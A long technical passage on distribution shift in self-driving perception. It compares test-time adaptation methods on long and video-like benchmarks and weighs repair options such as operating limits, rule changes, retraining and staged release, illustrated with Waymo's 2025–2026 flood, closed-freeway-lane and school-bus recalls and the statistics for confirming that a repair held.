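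NOTE did worse in tests by rival researchers. On CIFAR100-C, its error rate was 73.8 per cent in Yuan and colleagues' test, 53.8 in Tomar and colleagues' and 54.5 in Wang and colleagues', all worse than the unadapted network. One possible reason is that these studies started from ready-made networks. Settings also seem to matter a great deal. Yuan's and Wang's groups bunched the classes to the same degree and had almost identical unadapted error rates, but for LAME, which adjusts the network's outputs and leaves its weights alone, they reported error rates of 40.5 and 68.3 per cent respectively. Operators should rerun a method on their own network and recordings before relying on its published error rate.

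### Long runs and conditions that return

A car may run for years, so an hour-long test shows little about whether a method will keep working. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test with runs of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual benchmark. Each image has two distortions, and over the run one fades while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They kept the difficulty constant throughout, so harder images could not explain a fall in accuracy.

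They also tried a deliberately crude baseline called RDumb. It adapts the model by reducing the entropy of its predictions, skips uncertain and repetitive images, and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | Usual benchmark | Long test, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recalculated statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
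| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA (teacher and student) | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive images) | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA did better than every earlier method on the usual benchmark but was close to useless on the long one. Of the earlier methods that update weights, only EATA stayed more accurate than the unadapted network on the long test, except with a vision transformer, a newer network design, where it scored 38.5 per cent compared with 42.0 unadapted. Resetting raised that network's accuracy to 50.2 per cent. Resetting helped all nine networks tested, but the three transformers gained only 3 to 8 points, while the other six gained 11 to 22. Newer networks may therefore gain less from adapting.

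The images in this test were not grouped by class, so the collapse came from long adaptation alone. Correlation between successive images can cause collapse much sooner. In Yuan and colleagues' test, Tent had an error rate of 93 per cent on the third distortion, within 30,000 images, or 50 minutes of video at ten frames a second. RDumb resets after 64,000 images, or about an hour and 47 minutes at the same frame rate. RDumb adapts more cautiously than Tent, but a reset interval chosen on shuffled images could still be too long for driving video.

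*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. A reset in the middle of a fog bank removes the network's adaptation when the car most needs it. Wang and colleagues instead restore the original γ and β when the average gap from the training data over a short window exceeds the average over a long window by a set factor, which suggests that the car has entered new conditions.

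Recurring conditions need to be tested separately, because a network that performs well the first time it meets fog may do worse the tenth time, and a single pass through each condition would miss this. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) runs a network through the same series of CIFAR10-C distortions 20 times, and 40 times in a further test. Its method, PeTTA, limits how much the network can change and keeps adjusting the strength of that limit. Performance held up through all the repetitions with PeTTA, but got worse over time when the limit was fixed or absent.

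### From sorted photographs to video

Most of these benchmarks create correlation by sorting still photographs by class, so the stream might contain 50 different dogs in a row, whereas a camera would record the same dog 50 times. When Alhuwaider and colleagues repeated images to imitate video, RoTTA's error rate rose from 27.6 to 66.8 per cent, well above the fixed network's 44.1. RoTTA's memory balances classes but can still fill up with near-copies.

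The researchers' benchmark of tracked objects contains over 220,000 images of about 23,000 objects in 21 classes, so a batch of 64 consecutive images would show only about seven objects. They compared adaptation methods on three kinds of distorted stream.

| Stream | SHOT-IM | Tent | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame per object, shuffled | 39.3% | 46.8% | 53.4% |
| Whole sequences in random order | 94.7% | 94.0% | 51.3% |
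| Whole sequences, classes in bunches | 95.1% | 94.0% | 79.3% |

SHOT-IM, the best method on shuffled frames, did no better than guessing on whole sequences. It rewards predictions that are individually confident but spread over many classes, a poor goal for a batch of seven objects. RoTTA went from worst of the three methods to best. The unadapted network's error rate, 62.4 per cent on the shuffled frames, should be about the same on all three streams. Compared with that rate, RoTTA lowered the error when the sequences came in random order but raised it when the classes also came in bunches, as they do on a motorway.

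Alhuwaider and colleagues blame the memory, which starts empty and may hold no example of a class until that class appears. Their remedy, AdvMem, fills the memory in advance with artificial images, made by altering random noise until the network assigns it to a chosen class. With AdvMem, SHOT-IM's error rate on whole sequences in random order was 48.9 per cent, the lowest in that test. When examples of the same class arrived together, the lowest error rate was RoTTA's 75.5 per cent, still higher than without adaptation.

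Tomar and colleagues tested UnMix-TNS on full video frames with added noise, rain or snow. It reduced the average error rate from 70.4 per cent for the unadapted model to 68.6 per cent on ImageNet-VID, and from 81.7 to 81.1 per cent on LaSOT. These reductions were much smaller than the one on CIFAR10-C, which was nearly 17 points. On ImageNet-VID, UnMix-TNS helped with noise and rain but raised the error rate in snow from 49.2 to 51.8 per cent. Recalculating the statistics in the ordinary way gave error rates of 92.0 per cent on ImageNet-VID and 96.8 per cent on LaSOT.

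LAME did slightly better than UnMix-TNS on both sets of videos, with 68.0 and 78.9 per cent. It assumes that similar images in a batch probably have the same label, which is usually true of video. On the rainy KITTI frames, its error rate was 11.3 per cent, compared with 10.9 for NOTE and 12.3 for the unadapted model. Those differences are within the variation between training runs, so they are only weak evidence that careful adaptation helps. The KITTI test does provide strong evidence that careless adaptation does harm.

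Some newer work uses the order of the stream as information. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) keeps a running estimate of the current class, updates it with each prediction, and can be added to a method such as Tent. It reports gains on camera-trap pictures, wearable sensors and social-media posts. An optional check moves the results back towards the original predictions when the order seems uninformative, which prevented significant losses on nearly independent data. Like any smoothing, though, the method could prolong an error that the network repeats from frame to frame.

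These tests measure how well a model classifies an image or an already located object. A detector must also locate objects, and a street scene contains so much background that a single class may skew a detector's statistics less than a classifier's. Adaptation therefore needs a separate test with detectors on real roads.

### Freeze, reset or adapt

For a network that controls braking or steering, freezing the weights is the better default. On the rainy KITTI frames, the best method gained 1.4 points and Tent lost 27. A method that gained or lost by these amounts would have to succeed about 95 per cent of the time to break even. An operator can get some of the benefit of adaptation while keeping the weights frozen in deployment, by training the network with NOTE's selective normalization or by adjusting the outputs as LAME does.

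Adaptation makes more sense when conditions differ greatly from the training data and last for hours, and when a wrong answer does little harm, as with a camera that counts animals. The operator should then limit how far the weights can move and reset them at convenient moments, such as the start of each trip. Running a frozen copy of the network alongside would provide a version to return to, but would roughly double the computation. Growing disagreement between the two copies is a good reason to reset, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

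Adaptation also undermines some of the monitors meant to detect its failures. Entropy reduction raises the network's confidence whether its predictions are right or wrong, so an alarm triggered by low confidence may not go off as the network gets worse. A failure predictor trained on the original weights fits the network less well as those weights change. Alarms for harmful change still work if people label a random sample of encounters, but a fleet average could hide a few cars whose networks have collapsed.

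Approval is harder too, because a test score applies only to the weights that were tested. If 1,000 cars adapt separately, they will soon be running 1,000 different, untested networks. A regulator or safety team would instead have to approve the adaptation procedure, including its limits and reset rule, after testing it on long recordings that are played in their original order and in which the same conditions recur.

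Such a test needs far more data than a test of a frozen network. An early mistake can affect every later frame until the next reset, so the independent unit is the whole stretch between resets rather than the scene. A thousand hours of recordings contain 180,000 scenes of 20 seconds, but only about 560 stretches of an hour and 47 minutes.

To reproduce a failure, investigators need the weights the model had when it failed. Storing them is easy if the adaptation method changes few of them, and NOTE updates only about 0.02 per cent of the parameters in one common network. Gong and colleagues warn that learning from unlabelled input also exposes a model to biased data and deliberate attack, since anyone who controls what the camera records can influence the weights as well as the current output.

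A reset discards whatever the network has learned while adapting, good or bad. A car that faces low sun every evening would have to adapt again each time, so a recurring weakness is usually a reason to retrain the network with labelled data.

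## Choosing and making a repair

Retraining a network takes weeks or months, and the cars may fail in the same way again tomorrow. Operators therefore usually start with a faster, cruder repair and keep it in place until a better one is ready. The table lists the main options from fastest to slowest. The times are approximate because they depend on how much testing a company does before each change.

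| Repair | Typical time | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict where or when the system operates | Hours to days | Encounters the operator can predict | The fault itself, and encounters nobody predicted | Lost trips |
| Mark known places on the map | Hours to days | Causes that stay in one place | The same cause anywhere else | Upkeep as places change |
| Change a rule | Days to weeks | A wrong reaction to something the system detects | Anything the system fails to detect | Unnecessary stops and slower driving |
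| Collect data and retrain | Weeks to months | Conditions that the sensors record but the network handles badly | Conditions missing from the new data | Labelling, computing, retesting and new errors |
| Change the sensors | Months to years | Conditions in which the current sensors record too little | Faults in later software | New hardware in every car, and new training data |

Engineers need to know which step failed before they can choose a repair. Training on more pictures of deep water won't help a car that already detects the water but drives into it, and a new rule for fog does nothing if the car can't tell it is in fog.

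### Interim limits after a flood

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather.

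Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to rule out driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. All 3,791 affected cars had the new limits by the end of the day, and Waymo decided on a recall four days later. The filing of 6 May described the final remedy as still in development. In its reply, NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report.

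Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets after the April limits, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall covers only faster roads, so these may have been slower streets that the limits didn't cover. The limits may also have missed some floods, since weather forecasts are poor at predicting which streets will flood.

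The two-level example from earlier shows how much an imperfect limit can help. The system fails in 60 per cent of encounters under a condition that makes up 2 per cent of the total, and in 0.2 per cent of the rest. Suppose a weather rule keeps the cars away from 90 per cent of the encounters under that condition, but also from 8 per cent of the others. The failure rate in the remaining encounters falls from 1.4 to about 0.33 per cent, and the operator gives up nearly 10 per cent of all encounters. The lower failure rate justifies that loss for a few weeks, but the loss becomes a heavy burden if the rule stays in place for years.

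### Maps, rules and sensors

A mark on the map suits a cause that stays in one place, such as the bicycle rack in Milton Keynes that set off a false detection on every drive. The car can take another street or slow down there. It could also ignore detections at that spot, but this would be dangerous if a real pedestrian stood beside the rack. Marks go out of date, so someone has to delete this one if the council removes the rack.

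In the April flood, the car detected the water and then reacted wrongly. (Waymo's school-bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), involved a similar failure, in which cars stopped correctly and then drove on too early.) A new rule could correct the reaction, but the car would also have to perceive how deep the water is, because a rule that stops it for any standing water would stop it for puddles too. Suppose that 2 of every 100 stretches of water that the cars flag are too deep to cross. Stopping at all 100 would prevent two dangerous entries and cause 98 unnecessary stops, some of them in front of fast traffic.

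New sensors can help with failures that more training can't fix. A lidar, for example, can directly measure the distance to a blank wall, which a stereo camera can't do reliably. But data from a new sensor differ from the old recordings, so the change itself causes distribution shift, and engineers may have to record and label much of their data again.

### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

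Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows how hard it can be to repair a whole condition. In June, the company filed a recall over cars entering freeway construction zones, which covered 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation system. In November, it filed another over cars entering closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that this recall covered 4,488 cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system.

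| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put its first measures in place. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software. Freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June. |
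| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes. |
| 6 November | Waymo makes a change to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second recall. |

The first version of the June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It describes the planned remedy only in general terms. The amended version that NHTSA received on 2 July lists the changes. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also responds better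 to emergency vehicles in that situation. Outside the software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned construction zones in advance and made more remote assistance available for cars that enter one.

Several of these changes work only if the car first recognizes the situation. It won't slow down for a construction zone unless it detects that it may be in one, and it won't use its improved response to emergency vehicles unless it detects one. Adding safeguards after the recognition step therefore helps less than the number of changes suggests.

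NHTSA's filings do not establish that the two recalls concern the same fault. The June filing's field for related recalls is blank in both versions, but this is weak evidence that the recalls are unrelated, because the November recall did not yet exist. The link comes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said, according to CBS News, that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. In one, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates it to 5 November, so it appears to be separate from the three entries on 9 November. In the other, on 6 November, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

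If the condition is defined as "a freeway lane closed to traffic", no single repair covered all of it. More incidents followed the April measures, the June software and the 6 November change. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November filing, which said the 6 November change was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three more cars drove into closed freeway lanes only days after that change.

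The later incidents don't prove that the June software failed. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly before and after the update, so the failure rate may have dropped substantially. The incidents are also far from independent, as the 13 in April and May happened on only three days. The eight counted in the November filing began on 1 October, over three months after freeway driving resumed. The June repair may have covered only some kinds of closure, or a later update may have undone part of it, but there isn't enough public information to tell which.

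Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy when it announced the November recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the meantime, it had stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, which was the third time in eight months that it had used the fastest option on the list.

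### Why many scenes are worth more than many frames

When engineers do retrain, they gain little from sending a car past one closed lane and keeping every frame. At ten frames a second, the car records 10,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but they show the same few cones in the same light. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, even 10,000 frames split evenly among 50 separate scenes would be equivalent to only about 100 independent frames at a within-scene correlation of 0.5, and to fewer if the scenes shared the same weather.

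Now suppose the engineers take five frames from each of 300 scenes on different days and roads. At the same correlation, these 1,500 frames are worth

300 × 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 500

independent ones. At five minutes a frame, labelling them takes 125 hours, compared with 833 hours for the 10,000 frames from one drive.

The formula measures how precisely a sample estimates an average, so it may not exactly describe how much examples help in training. But in the lane-mapping and camera-trap studies, training on more images from the same places also did little to improve results at new ones.

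### Finding similar cases in fleet recordings

A fleet may already have recorded the 300 scenes among millions of others. Engineers can search for them in five steps:

1. Take a few dozen confirmed failures as seeds.
2. Turn the seeds and the recorded images into embeddings, and rank the recordings by similarity to the seeds. A common measure is the cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when two embeddings *a* and *b* point in the same direction.
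3. Narrow the results with the log, for example to hours when the sun was low and ahead of the car.
4. Keep a few frames from each encounter, and only one encounter from each place and day.
5. Label all of them, including those the current model got right, and set some whole scenes aside for testing.

Most fleets can't send all their video to a central store, so engineers can also put a small classifier in the cars that saves a clip whenever it detects a likely match. The classifier can be useful even if most of the clips it saves are false matches. Suppose one scene in 1,000 has the condition, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those scenes but also saves 1 per cent of the others. From a million scenes, it saves 900 clips that show the condition and 9,990 that don't. Only 8 per cent of the clips are useful, but people review about 10,900 scenes instead of the 900,000 they would have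 to check at random to find the same number.

The search favours cases that look like the seeds. If all the seeds showed ramp closure signs, as in the Phoenix incidents, the search might not return a lane closed by cones, as in the Bay Area. A model retrained on the results would then handle the signs but still drive between the cones. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding text searches for other forms of the same condition, such as barrels, flashing arrows or workers with flags.

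Active learning is a related approach in which a program chooses the unlabelled examples expected to improve the model most, often those on which the model is uncertain or several networks disagree. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi, Chitta and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2020) compared this with selection by people for detecting pedestrians and bicycles at night. The automatically chosen images improved average precision about three times as much as the manually chosen ones for pedestrians, and over four times as much for bicycles. These figures are ratios between two gains, so they can be large even when both gains are small.

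Choosing only uncertain examples for labelling would miss the confident errors that Kang and colleagues found with their rules. They therefore used the rules to choose examples, which cut labelling costs by up to 40 per cent compared with choosing by uncertainty. That is their best case, and the average saving should be smaller. Any selection method also needs a limit on frames per scene, because if one frame is uncertain, its neighbours probably are too.

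### How a repair breaks something else

The network uses the same weights for every input, so changing them to handle closed lanes better can also change how it handles other inputs. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Researchers call it forgetting when training on new data makes a network worse at what it learned before.

Suppose *g*(new) and *g*(old) are the gradients of the loss on the new and old data, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights raises each loss fastest. A small training step of size η against *g*(new) changes the loss on the old data by about

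−η *g*(old) · *g*(new)

If the gradients of the old and new losses point in similar directions, the step reduces both losses. If they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. This rise isn't visible when training on the new examples alone.

The overall error rate can hide regressions, because

new error rate = old error rate − share of cases fixed + share of cases broken

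If an update reduces failures from 140 to 90 in 10,000 encounters, it may have fixed 50 failures and introduced none, or fixed 120 and introduced 70. Engineers can tell which only by running both versions on the same encounters.

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019), Chaudhry, Rohrbach, Elhoseiny and colleagues trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and found that keeping just one old example per class for replay improved performance by 7 to 17 per cent. A fleet operator can replay far more. But replay protects performance only in conditions that appear in the replayed examples, so a random sample of motorway driving would do little to preserve detection of pedestrians in wheelchairs.

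Engineers can also train against regressions directly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong, Kundu and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty for differing from the old model:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ *wᵢ* *d*(new output on *xᵢ*, old output on *xᵢ*)

Here *d* measures the difference between the two outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher λ makes regressions less likely but limits how much the update can fix. The weight *wᵢ* is larger for examples that the old model got right. Equal weights would also push the new model to copy the old one's mistakes, including the weakness the engineers are trying to repair. The method reduced regressions in image classification, and using several networks together as the old model reduced them further.

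A third method averages the weights of the two versions:

*w* = (1 − α) *w*(old) + α *w*(new)

The result is the old network when α is 0 and the new one when α is 1. Averaging usually works only if the new network's training started from the old one, since two networks trained separately may use the same weight for different purposes. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP further on ImageNet, then averaged the old and new weights. Compared with earlier methods, averaging raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet and by 4 to 6 points on five related test sets with shifted distributions. Averaging takes almost no computation, and engineers can try ten values of α in an afternoon. But each value gives a different network, and the one they choose needs the same tests as any other update.

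These gains are for classifying still images. A detector that has to find a partly hidden cyclist in video could gain more or less, so a team repairing one should test each method on its own recordings.

### Fewer failures in total, more elsewhere

Suppose engineers retrain the system from the two-level example. Under the weak condition, its failure rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Everywhere else, it rises from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. In 10,000 encounters, the numbers are:

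| | Encounters | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak condition | 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | about 20 | about 69 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 140 | about 89 |

The total failure rate falls from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent, but failures outside the weak condition become 3.5 times as common, and 98 per cent of encounters occur outside it.

The update prevents 100 failures and adds 49, so it does more harm than good if the added failures are on average more than about twice as harmful as the prevented ones. That could easily be true if the old failures were mostly needless stops in fog and the new ones are missed cyclists. The update may also put different people at risk. A lower total number of failures isn't enough to justify an update that protects passengers on freeways but puts pedestrians in towns at greater risk.

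The result also depends on how common the weak condition is. If it makes up a share *q* of encounters, the update lowers the total only when

0.50 × *q* > 0.005 × (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above about 1 per cent. In a city where the condition never occurs, the update simply raises the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. An operator could release it in foggy cities and keep the old version in dry ones, at the cost of maintaining two versions.

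The distribution of the added failures also matters. If they are spread evenly, the chance that one failure is followed by another under the same condition drops from 52 to about 3 per cent, and failures no longer come in runs. If they all fall in 1 per cent of the other encounters, the system fails about half the time there, and the chance of a repeat is still about 30 per cent. The engineers would then have replaced a weakness they understood with one they have not yet found. Drivers who supervise such a system face a similar problem, because they may have learned to watch it closely in fog and trust it everywhere else.

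Finally, the operator should compare the update with the limits already in place. Under the weather rule described earlier, the old software fails in 0.33 per cent of the remaining encounters. The new software would fail in about 0.72 per cent of them, because the rule already avoids most of the cases that the update fixes, so the old software is safer while the rule stays in force. Lifting the rule and releasing the update would bring back the lost trips but raise the failure rate to 0.9 per cent, nearly three times the current rate.

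It may be better to keep both networks and use the new one only when the car detects the weak condition. If the car detects the condition 90 per cent of the time and wrongly reports it in 8 per cent of other encounters, the total failure rate without any weather rule is about 0.54 per cent. That is lower than either network achieves alone, but using both requires more computing power in the car and a reliable way to detect the condition. If the engineers have neither, they can keep the weather rule and retrain again with more replay.

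## Checking that a repair held

Once a repair is in the cars, engineers still have to find out whether the failure has become rarer on the road. A fault that appears once in 2,000 encounters can stay away for weeks by luck, so a quiet month proves little. A sound check has five steps:

1. Define the condition and the failure before looking at any results.
2. Replay the old failures on the new software.
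3. Test the new software in new scenes of the same kind.
4. Release it to a few cars first, then to the rest in stages.
5. Count the failures in use and divide by the number of encounters.

### Defining the failure first

A team that writes its definition of a failure after seeing the results can leave out the awkward cases. Waymo's school-bus recall shows how much the wording matters. In Waymo's recall filing, published by NHTSA, the defect covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on its side). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo from a week earlier, more broadly covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is doing so or is finishing, and passing it whenever the stop arm is out. A car that never slowed down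 counts as a failure under NHTSA's definition but not under Waymo's.

The definition of a failure should describe what the car did, whatever the cause. If engineers count only failures with the cause they repaired, they will miss a second fault that produces the same danger.

### Old failures and new scenes

To replay a failure, engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the new software. They should run the old version first, because if it doesn't fail again, a pass by the new version doesn't show that the repair worked. The recording also stops being realistic once the new software acts differently. If the old version drove off and the new one waits, the recorded images no longer match the car's position, so the engineers need a simulator for the rest of the scene.

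Passing every replay of past failures is weak evidence that a repair held. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to its school-bus fault. Even if those were 12 random encounters of the relevant kind, passing all of them would show only that the new software fails in less than 22 per cent of such encounters. They are also far from random, since engineers who have studied these failures will write software that handles them. Replaying ordinary encounters as well can reveal regressions.

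New scenes are a better test, and engineers can stage them with a real bus. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson said that the company had collected data with the Austin school district on "various light patterns and conditions". Staging saves a lot of time if the failure appears much more often in the staged scenes than in ordinary driving. Suppose the old software fails in 40 per cent of a varied set of staged encounters. By the rule of three, 75 independent encounters without a failure are enough to show that the new software's rate is below 4 per cent, a tenth of the old rate. That result holds only for the situations the engineers thought to stage, so they still need evidence from the road.

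### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm a bad update can do. Suppose a fleet meets 4,000 stopped school buses a week and the operator gives the update to 5 per cent of its cars. Those cars meet 200 buses in the first week. If they handle all 200 correctly, their failure rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. A sample of that size would reveal a gross fault but would probably miss one that occurs once in 2,000 encounters.

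Staging the update also allows a fair comparison, since cars with the old and new versions drive in the same city in the same weeks. The operator should choose at random which cars get the update first. But if the fault is dangerous, it would be hard to justify leaving the old version on half the fleet just to get a better comparison.

Waymo deployed its school-bus fix in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, so two cars in Austin could have had different software on the same day. In a letter of 20 November, the school district said five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo reported software updates, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). Some of those cars may still have had the old version. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the exact software version in each incident, which is the right way to sort them.

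### How many encounters it takes

Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, and engineers want to show that a repair has cut the rate to 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, they need 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 independent encounters without a failure. Each failure they see raises the number of encounters they need.

| Failures seen after the repair | Encounters needed to show any fall | Encounters needed to show a tenfold fall |
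|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 12,600 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 21,000 | 210,000 |

A repair can meet its target and still be hard to confirm. If the new failure rate is exactly 1 in 20,000 encounters, the chance of seeing no failures in 60,000 encounters is only 5 per cent. If the new rate is 1 in 200,000, a hundredfold improvement on the rate before the repair, the chance is 74 per cent.

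The failure rate before the repair is uncertain too. If the engineers estimated it from 12 failures in 24,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 1 in 3,900. To show a tenfold fall from that rate, they would need about 117,000 encounters without a failure.

### Clustering and unrecorded failures

Encounters with school buses are seldom independent. A bus stops at the same places every school morning, and the fleet's cars pass it there in similar light. Suppose each stop supplies five encounters, and the correlation between outcomes at the same stop is 0.25. By the formula for effective sample size, five encounters are then worth

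5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5

independent ones, so the engineers need 120,000 encounters instead of 60,000. If every encounter at a stop had the same outcome, they would need 300,000. When the new software has no failures, its data can't reveal the correlation, so the engineers have to estimate it from the old failures.

The calculation also assumes that somebody records every failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and people record only a share *d* of failures, the recorded rate is *dp*. Seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters then gives

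*p* ≤ 3/(*dn*)

and the number of encounters needed rises to 60,000/*d*.

| Share of failures recorded | Independent encounters | Five encounters per stop, correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Half | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| A tenth | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |

An operator can estimate *d* by comparing two sources. Suppose cameras on the buses record 20 failures and the cars' own logs record 15, with 10 failures in both. The logs recorded half of the failures the cameras recorded, so they probably recorded about half of all failures, which puts the total at about 30. This total is too low if some failures are hard for both sources to detect.

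A change in *d* can also look like a change in the software. If schools stop checking their footage, recorded failures fall without any repair. If a news story makes people watch more closely, recorded failures can rise even while the cars improve.

### How the school-bus fault arose

Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to the recall filing, this feature caused the fault only after a software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

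According to Waymo, the fault was in prediction and yielding, and the sensors kept working throughout. The regression came from combining a new prediction method with an older feature, so engineers who tested either one alone could have missed it.

On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

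Waymo dates the first known event to the same day. A car slowed to 5 miles (8 kilometres) an hour for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation. Waymo's description differs from NHTSA's, so they may describe separate incidents.

In October, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in such events to the new release. On 30 October, the company decided to deploy a fix outside its normal schedule. With the fix, the software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The fix also included other changes to behaviour around school buses. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The fix had reached every affected car more than three weeks earlier, so the recall required no further work on them.

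### Violations after the fix

By the time Waymo filed the recall, there was evidence that the problem had continued. On 1 December, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, quoted by FOX Business. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that it was the district's 20th citation of the school year. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students, but the company refused. When it announced the recall four days later, it said the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

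The 12 citations in the recall filing date from 25 September to 14 November and don't include the 1 December incident. Waymo may have thought that incident had another cause, or may not have finished analysing it. Waymo's total also covers only citations it had linked to one fault, while the district's covers every illegal pass. The district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, so it may include violations from before the faulty release reached most cars.

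By mid-January the count had risen to 24, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At least five of those violations came after the fix, in about five and a half school weeks, or 0.9 a week. Before December, the district had recorded 19 in about 13 school weeks, or 1.5 a week. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of five or fewer violations in that period would still have been about one in five. In January, these counts were enough to show that the fix had not ended the problem, but not whether it had helped.

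### The remote assistant's answer

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road to pick up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

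In January, as in the recall, the car stopped for a bus and then moved off too soon. But in the recall, the software itself decided that the car was in the way, whereas in January the car acted on a wrong answer from a person. Correcting the yielding logic would not have prevented that, and replaying the autumn failures would probably not have revealed the problem unless one of them also involved a wrong answer.

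Perception may have played a part, because a car that had clearly recognized the flashing lights would seem to have no reason to query the agent. The NTSB has not yet explained why the car did so or what the agent could see. Nor has it determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents it is investigating.

Suppose a car asks for help in 5 per cent of its encounters with school buses, and the agent wrongly tells it to proceed in 1 per cent of those cases. If the car always obeys, it will fail in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, even if its yielding software is perfect. Engineers can test whether the car obeys wrong answers by giving it some in simulation. They can also show agents recorded clips with known answers and count the mistakes. If agents often get the same kind of clip wrong, perhaps because the flashing lights are hard to see on their screens, the human step has a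 systematic weakness too.

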